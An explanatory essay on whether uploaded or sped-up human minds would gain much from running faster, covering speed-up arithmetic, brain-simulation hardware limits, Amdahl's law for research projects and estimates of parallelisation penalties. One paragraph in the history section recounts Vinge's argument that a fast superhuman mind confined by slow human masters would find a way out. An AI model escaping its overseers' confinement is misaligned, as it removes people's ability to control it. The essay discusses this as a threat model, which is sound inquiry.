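# Would sped-up human minds or uploaded researchers gain much from running faster?

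## What does it mean to run a human mind faster?

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a hypothetical technology for creating a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The model is called an *emulation* or upload. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the process to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding how it works, as long as she knows the language it is written in. Engineers would likewise model the brain one small unit at a time (a synapse, a cell, or a cluster of cells). They would need to know how each unit responds to its neighbours, but not how the whole brain produces a thought.

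No human emulation exists, and work on brain emulation so far concerns much smaller animals. Claims about sped-up people therefore rest on thought experiments, arithmetic, or inference from existing people and machines.

Neurons set the pace of a biological brain, but a computer model of that brain can go through the same sequence of states in less time on faster hardware. The *speed-up factor* is the number of hours of thinking a mind does in one hour of calendar time. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about an economy of emulations, shortens "emulation" to "em" and calls an em running at 1,000 times human speed a "kilo-em".

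Running a mind faster in this sense does not make it more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as independent in *The Singularity*. A chemist running at 1,000 times normal speed has the same ideas she would have had anyway and gets stuck in the same places, only sooner.

Her time can now be measured in two ways. *Calendar time* is time as clocks in the outside world measure it, and *subjective time* is time as she thinks and experiences it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how much the two can differ, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Sentience and clock speed*. If a court sentences an upload to four years in prison, the sentence might last many millennia for the prisoner if it is counted in calendar time, or be over in a couple of calendar days if it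 is counted in subjective time.

Converting between the clocks takes only multiplication. The table shows how long a stretch of calendar time lasts for the mind.

| Speed-up factor | One hour | One day | One week | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30x | 30 hours | 30 days | 30 weeks (7 months) | 30 years |
| 1,000x | 42 days | 2.7 years | 19 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000,000x | 114 years | 2,700 years | 19,000 years | 1 million years |

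These figures count every hour, including sleep. At 1,000x, a person who keeps human habits and works a forty-hour week gets about 240 working hours, or six weeks of work, out of one calendar hour.

To a sped-up mind, the outside world seems to slow down by the same factor. If a colleague at normal speed takes five seconds to say a sentence, a listener running at 30x experiences it as two and a half minutes. At 1,000x the sentence lasts 83 minutes, and at 1,000,000x it lasts 58 days. Someone at 30x could still take part in ordinary business, with some irritation, but at 1,000,000x conversation with people at normal speed would be practically impossible.

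All this assumes that a brain process running 1,000 times faster carries 1,000 times as much experienced time, and some philosophers question that. Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, points out that time would presumably seem to pass at its normal rate to a brain emulation at high clock speed. He then considers the theory that time feels slow when we notice our thoughts outpacing the events around us. He argues that if felt duration is only this, a pain is no worse for feeling longer, because the relative speed of a person's thoughts doesn't affect how bad a pain is. A reader who replied to Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the ordinary view could probably survive, and pictured two identical brains undergoing the same events, one at twice the speed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a harder puzzle from the philosopher Shiller: if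 someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience for 1,000 years, does the experience stretch over the gap, or does the subject feel nothing? Mogensen's argument is about welfare, whereas a research project depends on how many thoughts the researcher gets through, so the table still holds as a count of thinking done, though it is less secure as a measure of what the years would be like to live through.

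### One person, a team or a whole society

Much of the disagreement about fast minds comes from people picturing different things speeding up.

If a single biologist runs at 1,000x while everyone else stays at normal speed, she waits six weeks for an answer that takes a colleague an hour to write, and nearly three years for a cell culture that needs a day to grow. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected the earliest uploads to be in roughly this position. He wrote that a fast upload could quickly master the book-learning of a new job, but that most learning on the job comes from watching and working with other people, who would still be slow. Most of the physical processes that the upload had to manage would be slow too. Hanson concluded that running very much faster than usual might not repay the cost of the hardware. The biologist's savings would also grow slowly in her subjective time, since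 an account that pays 5% per calendar year would pay her 5% per subjective millennium.

If her whole team runs at 1,000x, she no longer waits for colleagues, and meetings, arguments and supervision all happen at the team's own pace. Hanson expected speed to be more useful at this point, once whole communities of uploads settled on a common faster standard. The culture still takes a day, though, and the team has to live close together. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that uploads at this speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres of each other. A signal at the speed of light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which they experience as a tenth of a second, about the length of a human reaction. By the same calculation, colleagues at a million times normal speed would have to be within 15 metres of each other.

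In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) considered speeding up a whole society in a world that consists almost entirely of computation, so that everything inside and outside the individual accelerates together. He argued that the inhabitants would at first notice no change, but that places would seem to move apart, because more subjective time would pass while a message crossed the same physical distance. To observers on a neighboring planet that had not sped up, the society's history would unfold much faster.

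Moravec's argument holds only if everything that matters is computation. An emulated society that still depends on mines, chip factories and living cells would gain less from running faster. Hanson, who has long studied emulation economies, calls it a myth that faster emulations would by themselves speed up economic growth much. He does expect such an economy to double every few weeks, but he bases that estimate on historical growth trends and on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment. He attributes most of the faster growth to factories being able to produce workers as quickly as machines.

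### Serial speed and parallel labour

A computer that can run one person at 1,000 times normal speed might instead run 1,000 copies of her at normal speed. Either way, a calendar year yields 1,000 subjective person-years of work, but the two options are far from interchangeable.

*Serial speed* is how fast one mind works through steps that must be done in order. *Parallel labour* is many minds working at the same time. If a proof needs forty years of thought, with each lemma resting on the one before, a mathematician running at 1,000x finishes it in about two weeks. A thousand mathematicians at normal speed can't start on a lemma until someone has proved the one before it, so they may have little to show after a year. But if the work is 1,000 unrelated problems that would each take one mathematician a year at normal speed, both finish in a year.

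The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5*, a commentary on a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running ten times faster finds it ten times sooner. Ten people searching in parallel at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one of them would have, depending on who gets lucky. Groups also spend effort communicating and duplicating each other's work. This loss, the *parallelisation penalty*, grows as more minds share a task.

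The post also suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. It raises diversity as a counterexample, since a group brings different knowledge and approaches to a problem, but replies that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. That may be right for a machine designed from scratch. The argument seems weaker for an emulation, who remains one person with one education and may spend 1,000 subjective years missing something a colleague from another department would have seen quickly. In practice nobody would have to choose between a fast mind and a group, because a sped-up team has both serial speed and parallel labour. The difficulty is knowing which of the two a given project needs more of.

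### Where the idea came from

As early as 1992, Moravec remarked in an essay that a mind on fast enough hardware might experience a year of thinking in one second of real time, which implies a speedup factor of about 30 million.

A year later the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the idea to argue against the hope that people could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, in contact only with masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out. Five such years would take under three minutes of the masters' time. Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity", and he suspected that speed alone would no more give a human mind superhuman insight than it would give a dog human insight.

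Hanson's 1994 essay brought in the economics, and treated speed as something an upload would buy when it paid and do without when it didn't. Yudkowsky made a far more dramatic claim two years later. According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out the same argument in 1985. It begins with the observation that computers double in speed roughly every two years. Suppose the designers of computers are themselves minds running on computers, and suppose each doubling takes them two *subjective* years of work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

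$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After four years, on paper, speed is infinite.

Hanson answered a version of this on a mailing list for technological optimists. His reply (1996), headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, made two points in two lines: computer power is not the same as smartness, and Yudkowsky needed to give a more detailed argument that it would double every two subjective years. The second point is the stronger objection. The series of doubling times converges only if *all* the work in each doubling is thinking. If every new generation of chips also needs a month of fabrication that faster thinking can't shorten, the intervals shrink towards a month, and speed keeps doubling but never reaches infinity.

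Yudkowsky published his essay "Staring Into the Singularity" and announced it the next day in a message titled *Sites* (1996). Ten days after that, in another message, *Nanotechnology* (1996), he gave a stranger a short version of the argument, with doublings every eighteen months, and added that the arguments were "actually totally implausible". He explained that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

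In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the best-known version, a "speed superintelligence" that does what a human mind does but faster. He distinguished it from systems that gain their power from numbers or from better thinking. His simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000x, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At 1,000,000x, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The blogger Milan reprints the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom's figures are about right, since a five-hour afternoon at 10,000x comes to 5.7 years and an eight-hour day at 1,000,000x comes to a little over 900 years.

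Bostrom then gives the example of a friend dropping a teacup. A mind running at 10,000x would see the cup fall towards the carpet over several hours, while the friend's face slowly showed dismay, and would have time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a slight overestimate, since a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is 75 minutes at that speed.

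### Two doubts

Ordering the new cup is quick. But if the shop delivers the next day, the cup arrives 27 subjective years later.

The world does not speed up with the mind. This is the first doubt about the value of speed, and the core of the technology writer Kevin Kelly's objection to expecting sudden breakthroughs from fast thinkers. The thesis in Bostrom's example is finished by the evening only if its author never needs a measurement that takes longer than that. A project's *waiting share* is the fraction of its original duration that faster thinking cannot shorten. It largely determines the *research multiplier*, which is how many times more research progress people make per calendar year than they would without the speed-up. The multiplier depends on the work as well as on the mind and its hardware, so a speed-up factor of 1,000 may produce a far lower multiplier.

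The second doubt is that the person may not last. Vinge thought that a mind of the weakly superhuman kind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time", without saying why. At a million times normal speed, three weeks is about 57,000 years. Later in the same essay, when discussing immortality, he gave a much shorter time, saying that a mind whose capacity never grows would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. In 1994 Hanson guessed that uploads might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. By *The Age of Em* he had settled on a few centuries, reasoning that brains grow inflexible with experience, like other complex systems that adapt to particular surroundings.

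None of these numbers is based on observation, since nobody has lived for even two centuries. They still matter, because running a researcher faster shortens her working life in calendar time by the same factor that it speeds up her work. If she can work for 300 subjective years, she lasts ten calendar years at 30x, less than four months at 1,000x, and under three hours at 1,000,000x.

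## How fast could an uploaded mind run, and what would speed cost?

Speed-up factors of 1,000 or a million are still assumptions, which people often defend by comparing clock rates. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor ticks about three billion times a second. At 200 firings a second, an emulated brain would seem to run about 15 million times faster than a living one.

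But a tick and a spike involve very different amounts of work. In one tick, a processor core does a little arithmetic for one neuron. The brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, and each keeps adding up its inputs between spikes. By one estimate, a second of human brain activity takes about 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations. A single core doing one operation per tick would need about a century to do them all. A computer can approach the speed of a brain only by dividing the work among a huge number of processors, and most of the difficulty comes from that division.

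### The work in one simulated millisecond

A brain simulation typically moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, computing the new state of every neuron and synapse at each step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists how many operations different models need per neuron. The simplest common model treats a neuron as an electrical circuit whose voltage rises with input, leaks away, and triggers a spike when it passes a threshold. It takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. A model that also tracks sodium and potassium ions moving through the cell membrane takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. At 1,000 operations per millisecond for each neuron, simulating 86 billion neurons takes 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per simulated second.

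Synapses add far more, because each neuron has thousands of them. The survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that a human-scale model running at normal speed would need about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The same model would need 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second at 1,000x and 10<sup>25</sup> at 1,000,000x. The 100,000-chip version of Colossus, the AI company xAI's computing cluster, has a theoretical peak of just over 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that peak, it could run the model at ten times normal speed.

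Nobody knows whether a model of this kind is detailed enough. The two reference models behind Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates leave out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories, so an upload built that way couldn't retain what it learned. They also leave out neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons) and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the simulation needs. Colossus could in theory run a person at 100,000x at the low end of that range, but would take 300 years to simulate one second at the high end.

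Even the number of synapses is uncertain. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) describes a calculation that implies about 350 trillion in the cortex alone, while other modellers assume 100 trillion for the whole brain.

### Moving data and signals

Moving data slows large simulations more than arithmetic does. A processor has to fetch a synapse's state from memory before it can update it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while over the same interval memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4.

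The time needed to read memory can limit how fast a simulated brain runs. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each processor in LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has 32 gigabytes of fast memory and reads it at about 4 terabytes per second. A single pass through that memory therefore takes 8 milliseconds. If a simulated brain filled the fast memory, and each step simulated 0.1 milliseconds and required reading all of it, the brain would run at least 80 times slower than a living one, however fast the arithmetic.

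One remedy is to update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. This can reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, but by less when many neurons fire at once. The other remedy is to spread the brain over more processors, so that each has less to read, but then more spikes must travel between processors. The average message in Feng and colleagues' simulation is only 357 bytes, while the network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Their program therefore bundles messages going the same way.

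Their program also takes advantage of the time nerve signals take to travel. In this model, a signal arrives on average about 76 steps after it is sent, or 7.6 milliseconds if a step stands for the usual 0.1 milliseconds. The computer can use that delay to deliver the message while it calculates other things.

Running the brain faster uses up this slack. At 1,000x, the 7.6 milliseconds become 7.6 microseconds. One hop through LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, so a message has time for about seven hops. At 1,000,000x, only 7.6 nanoseconds remain. Light travels 2.3 metres in that time, so the whole machine would have to fit in a small room. A single hop through a network like LineShine's would take about 140 times the available time, and more money would not help with this.

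A processor's clock rate limits how fast an uploaded mind could run. If the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, a processor at three billion ticks per second has 300,000 ticks for each step at normal speed, 300 at 1,000x, and 0.3 of a tick at 1,000,000x. A million-fold speed-up is therefore impossible for a machine that works in such steps on processors like today's, however many it uses. That speed would probably require circuits that physically behave like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do.

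### What a faster mind costs

Below those ceilings, the price of speed follows a simple rule that Hanson worked out while finishing *The Age of Em*. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains it with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, but her brain holds no more information than his, so she needs about the same amount of memory. If $M$ is the hourly cost of memory, $C$ the hourly cost of computing at normal speed and $s$ the speed-up factor, then

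$$\text{cost per calendar hour} = M + Cs, \qquad \text{cost per subjective hour} = C + \frac{M}{s}$$

When memory is cheap, the second expression is close to $C$ at any speed. A subjective year then costs about the same whether it takes a calendar year or nine hours, so the same budget could ideally run either one mind at 1,000x or about 1,000 minds at normal speed.

The rule also implies a slowest speed at which it makes sense to run someone. Slowing a mind down saves money until computing costs no more than memory, at $s = M/C$. Below that speed, there is little left to save because the memory cost remains. From estimates of the brain's computing power and storage, Hanson put the slowest economical speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, one second of experience takes more than 300 years.

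I would expect the break-even point on present hardware to be far higher.

*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI systems. Split across that many GPUs, the memory and computation figures above come to 50 to 150 gigabytes and 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second each, roughly what one current chip provides. Halving an upload's speed on these chips would save very little, because nearly all of them would still be needed to hold the brain in memory. Hanson's very slow minds make sense only if their owners can move them to cheap storage.

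One fast mind and 1,000 normal ones are not fully equivalent, and each option has advantages. The fast mind's disadvantage is that processors sharing a brain have to stay synchronized, which they do less efficiently as their number grows. Feng and colleagues measured this on LineShine. Their whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes (separate computers within the machine) to fit in memory. With four times as many, the simulation ran about 3.8 times faster, which is 94% of the ideal gain. A half-brain model did nearly as well up to 9,216 nodes, but the next doubling made it only about 1.5 times faster because communication had become the bottleneck. Going from normal speed to 1,000x takes ten doublings of speed. A thousand separate people avoid this loss because their brains don't have to exchange spikes and can run in different buildings.

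A thousand uploaded people would each need their own memory, 1 to 3 exabytes in total, while the one fast mind would need 1 to 3 petabytes. This makes little difference with ordinary GPUs, because the 20 million chips needed for the fast mind's arithmetic come with exabytes of memory anyway. Chips designed with more arithmetic capacity and less memory could make the fast mind the cheaper option, unless the communication problem prevented it.

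### Where brain simulation stands

No simulation in the table below reached even normal speed.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, Japan | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,482 seconds |
| Fudan University, China | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 120 seconds |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, Japan | 9 million | 26 billion | up to 32 seconds |

The K computer figure comes from a list of earlier simulations in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). In 2024, the Fudan team ran their human-scale model on about 14,000 GPUs for five minutes of biological time, which would have taken ten hours at that speed. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to GPUs waiting for data from their neighbours. The team had already simplified the model by giving each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few, and extrapolating the wiring from an MRI scan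 of one author's brain.

The mouse simulation covers much less brain in much more detail, modeling each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments. The Allen Institute in Seattle announced it in November 2025 with Japanese partners, who ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project and co-wrote the 2025 survey, told GeekWire that 32 times slower than real time was impressive for a system of this size, and that very detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as this model and about 4,000 times as many synapses. Matching the model's detail and speed at human scale would therefore take thousands of Fugakus, even if connecting them caused no slowdown.

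Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses in 2026, about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model. They report how efficiently the program uses the machine but don't compare its speed with a living brain's. To save memory, the program can discard synapses and regenerate them from a random seed when a spike arrives. In a test, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the baseline. Regenerating synapses works because the model draws its connections at random from statistical rules and never changes them. It wouldn't work for an upload, whose synapses hold what she has learned and change as she learns more.

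A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny, who cautions that matching the brain's size does not make a network a simulation of the brain.

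The Fudan model would have to run 120 times faster to reach normal speed and 120,000 times faster to reach 1,000 times normal speed. If simulation speed grew as fast as peak arithmetic speed, which triples every two years, reaching the first target would take about 9 years and the second about 21. If it improved only as fast as the links between chips, they would take about 28 and 70 years. Better software or a larger machine could shorten these times, and a more realistic brain model would lengthen them.

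### The shortage of data

Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, but they consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but usually leaves out the molecular details that determine how each connection behaves. Recordings of brain activity help, but a model can produce the same activity with different settings, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes.

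Computing power alone is not enough to emulate a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could simulate 2,000 simple ones. Yet no one has built a fully convincing emulation of the worm, partly because the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, for a few minutes. The largest piece of human brain tissue that researchers have imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain.

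Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he allows that it might take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many people. Emulating one particular chemist, with her memories and training, would be a further step.

How fast the first uploads would run depends partly on which obstacle is overcome last. If the last obstacle is getting the data, computers will have had decades to improve, and the first upload might run well above normal speed from the start. If it is computing power, the first upload would start at normal speed or below and get faster only as hardware improved. The survey's ranking of the obstacles suggests a fast start, unless researchers learn from the missing data that a working brain model needs far more detail than today's simulations include.

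## How much does faster thinking shorten a project that includes waiting?

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it well enough. He had come across this belief in an essay which claimed that even humans could probably solve the hard problems if they had hundreds of years to think, as a sped-up researcher would.

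Kelly replies that thinking is only part of science, "maybe even a small part". Nobody can work out how a cell ages just by thinking about the existing literature, which doesn't contain enough of the right data. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years to produce results. Physicists have to build a collider before they can find out what happens to subatomic particles. Kelly accepts that people will one day simulate a cell much faster than a real one lives, but they would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which would not speed up.

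He was writing about machines smarter than people. His argument applies even more strongly to an upload, who is faster than other people but no smarter. But the essay contains no estimate of how much of science is thinking, and the answer depends heavily on that. Faster thinking can save at most a tenth of the time on a project that is one-tenth thinking, but it could cut a project that is nine-tenths thinking to little more than a tenth of its original length.

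### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same reasoning works for a research project. Let $w$ be the waiting share and $s$ the speed-up factor, and count the project's original duration as 1. The waiting still takes $w$. The thinking used to take $1 - w$ and now takes $(1-w)/s$. The project therefore goes faster by a factor of

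$$\frac{1}{w + \dfrac{1-w}{s}}$$

As $s$ grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the gain approaches $1/w$ but never exceeds it.

Suppose a project takes 12 months, half of it thinking and half waiting. At 30x, the six months of thinking take six days. At 1,000x, they take about four and a half hours, so the whole project takes just over six months. Going from 30x to 1,000x saves less than six days, and going on to 1,000,000x saves only a few more hours. The researcher at 1,000x would also live through 500 subjective years of waiting, unless she slowed down or paused.

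Some projects involve much more waiting than this. One physicist reported that the first lab they worked in spent about three months designing and building an experiment, then almost a year collecting data around the clock. If the first three months count as thinking and the rest as waiting, the waiting share is about 0.8. Faster thinking could then shorten the project from about fifteen months to twelve at best, a gain of about 1.25x. The actual gain would be smaller, because building an experiment also involves ordering and assembling parts, which faster thinking would not speed up much.

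Someone had suggested testing whether people are the limiting factor in a lab by checking whether it runs all night, with researchers sometimes idle while they wait for results. The physicist replied that, in the physicist's experience, many labs do run all night.

The next table gives the gain for three smaller waiting shares.

| Waiting share | Gain at 30x | Gain at 1,000x | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
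| 0.5 | 1.9x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.1 | 7.7x | 9.9x | 10x |
| 0.01 | 23x | 91x | 100x |

Most of the gain comes from the first increases in thinking speed. A project reaches half its maximum speedup when the thinking takes as long as the waiting, which happens at a thinking speed of $s = (1-w)/w$. For a waiting share of $w = 0.1$, thinking needs to be only 9x faster.

The bottom row is the most surprising, because a waiting share of 0.01 seems negligible. A mathematician might spend three years on a problem, including 11 days waiting for a long computer calculation. At 1,000x, her thinking takes about 26 hours, but the calculation still takes 11 days, so waiting now makes up 91% of the project. To get even a 500-fold gain from a 1,000-fold speed-up, she would have to keep the waiting below nine hours for every year the project originally took.

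### Can the waiting change?

The amount of waiting, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed, depends partly on who else is running fast. Suppose a biologist's 12-month project consists of six months of her own thinking, three months of waiting for colleagues to do theirs, and three months of growing cells. If she alone speeds up, the waiting share is 0.5 and the project can go at most twice as fast. If her colleagues speed up too, she waits only for the cells, and the limit rises to four times as fast.

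Speeding up more people can also lengthen some waits. If all astronomers thought 30 times faster, they would probably ask for more telescope time, and the queue would grow.

People also think while they wait. If the biologist writes most of her paper while her cells are growing, writing that part faster won't end the project any sooner. Estimating her gain from her timesheet would then give too high a figure, because faster thinking shortens the project only when the next step has to wait for that thinking.

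Researchers can also try to reduce the waiting. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run several in parallel, or choose more useful ones. It suggests, for example, that chemists might build reaction networks that imitate the processes in a cell but run more quickly. This doesn't fully answer Kelly, since someone would still have to check that the imitation behaves like a cell. The suggestion about choosing experiments seems stronger, because it makes use of the extra thinking. *Think Twice* suggests that a more intelligent researcher might learn as much from ten experiments as a less intelligent one would from a thousand. This doesn't settle how far extra time could do the same for a researcher who is no more intelligent.

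Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size, but as John Gustafson pointed out in 1988, people with more powerful computers often take on larger jobs. A fast researcher might likewise keep the 12-month schedule, spend six months waiting for the same experiments, and fill the other six with 500 subjective years of thinking. A person at normal speed would need about 500 years to do all that, so by this measure the researcher gains 500x, compared with 2x under Amdahl's law.

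Both calculations are correct, but the 500x measures how much she thinks, not how much she discovers. If her data support only six months' worth of useful analysis, the rest of the 500 years adds little.

### One result or many

The formula gives the time one project takes, but a researcher can finish more projects each year by working on one while she waits for another. If each project takes a year at normal speed, half of it thinking and half waiting, she can finish two a year this way. At 1,000x, the thinking for each project takes about four and a half hours of calendar time, so she could in principle start 2,000 a year. Each result would still take just over six months to arrive, but 1,000 times as many would arrive each year.

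To do this, she would need about 1,000 experiments under way at any time, and the funding for them. The projects would also have to be independent. If the design of each experiment depends on the previous result, a series of ten takes about five years instead of ten, no matter how many others she has running.

*Think Twice* uses the Second World War to argue that innovation can speed up even when outside processes do not. It estimates that innovation ran three or four times faster than in a similar period before the war, and credits more money, more scientists, harder work and closer collaboration. This estimate is only an impression, and it counts radar and jet aircraft as wartime inventions, although Britain had working radar and Germany had flown a jet before the war began. Still, the example illustrates how a government can get more results per year by paying for more research at once,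 even if no single experiment runs faster.

### Is one fast mind better than many slow ones?

Running one mind at 900x, 30 minds at 30x, or 900 minds at normal speed all produce 900 subjective person-years of work per calendar year, and would ideally take about the same amount of computing. A simple way to compare them is

$$\text{effective labour} = s \times N^{\lambda}$$

where $N$ is the number of minds and $\lambda$ expresses the parallelisation penalty. If $\lambda$ is 1, there is no penalty and twice as many people get twice as much done. If it is 0, extra people add nothing. At 0.4, doubling the number of people raises output by 32%.

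Speed has no such exponent in this formula because a team running at 30x does the same work in a thirtieth of the time, provided it never has to wait for anything outside the team. Adding people changes the work itself, since they have to divide it up.

| $\lambda$ | One mind at 900x | 30 minds at 30x | 900 minds at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 324 | 117 |
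| 0.4 | 900 | 117 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 900 | 59 | 4 |

With $\lambda = 0.4$, 900 people at normal speed do only as much as one person at 15x speed. The case for speed over numbers depends heavily on this exponent, and the evidence for its value is poor.

### Where the estimates come from

Economists use $\lambda$ in an equation for technological progress that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

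Here $A$ is the level of technology, $I$ is the amount of research effort, and $\theta$ is a constant. The left side is the proportional growth rate of technology. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fits this equation to several kinds of research. Its most precise estimate of $\lambda$, from the chess program Stockfish, is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. This is close to the 0.4 in the table, but research effort here means the number of tests that volunteers' computers completed each day, not the number of programmers. The estimate therefore describes the effect of running more tests and gives only indirect evidence about adding minds.

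For productivity in the whole US economy, Erdil and colleagues estimated a value of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. A value above 1 would mean that researchers become more productive as their numbers grow, but the error is so large that the data can't rule out zero. The estimate is this imprecise because research effort and productivity rose together from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. If progress per researcher falls over such a period, the cause could be that ideas are getting harder to find or that researchers are getting in each other's way, and the two series are too similar to separate these explanations. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations.

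Estimates for other kinds of software are even less certain. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.3 to 6. This range combines a single figure for the field's average progress with a broad initial guess, so much of it reflects the guess.

In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled results from earlier economic studies and found a much lower average, around 0.2. At that value, doubling research resources would raise the output of new knowledge by only 15%. They also found some evidence of publication bias. The estimates tended to be higher when the original researchers measured resources by labour, which matters for uploads because the comparison between speed and numbers is about labour.

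None of these studies compared a fast researcher with a group of slow ones. When a country doubles its research workforce, the new recruits may be less able than the existing researchers, which lowers the measured $\lambda$. Copies of one upload would avoid this, since each would be as able as the original. They would also start with the same knowledge, so they wouldn't have to learn about each other's earlier work. But they would tend to have the same ideas. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

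The meaning of $\lambda$ also varies between models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the exponent applies to labour and computing power combined, so its value can't be used directly in $s \times N^\lambda$. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a post forecasting AI progress, complained that they saw no justification for its estimate of the diminishing returns to parallel labour.

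### Does one exponent work for every size of group?

A fixed $\lambda$ gives odd results for small groups. At 0.4, 1,000 average researchers get no more done than one average researcher at 16x. In an online debate about AI research, a forecaster found this close to crazy. The same exponent also makes 1,000 researchers equivalent to 100 running at 2.5x, which the forecaster thought might be true and found fairly reasonable. Both judgments make sense if the first few colleagues are much more useful than the last few hundred. The penalty is then milder in small groups, and the figure of 15 for 900 minds at normal speed is too low.

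A fixed exponent may be too optimistic for very large groups, because with any $\lambda$ above zero, enough people can produce any desired rate of progress. Trammell argues that this is implausible, using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that the tools people have at any given time for dividing up work and combining the results limit how much research effort they can use at once. Better tools raise the limit, but developing them also takes research.

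Trammell gives two reasons for such a limit in AI research. One is that researchers have to coordinate, which a single fast mind mostly avoids. The other is that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and a fast mind has to wait for those too. He calls the size of these effects an important empirical question that "has barely been studied". He suggests, for example, giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period to see when the extra agents stop helping.

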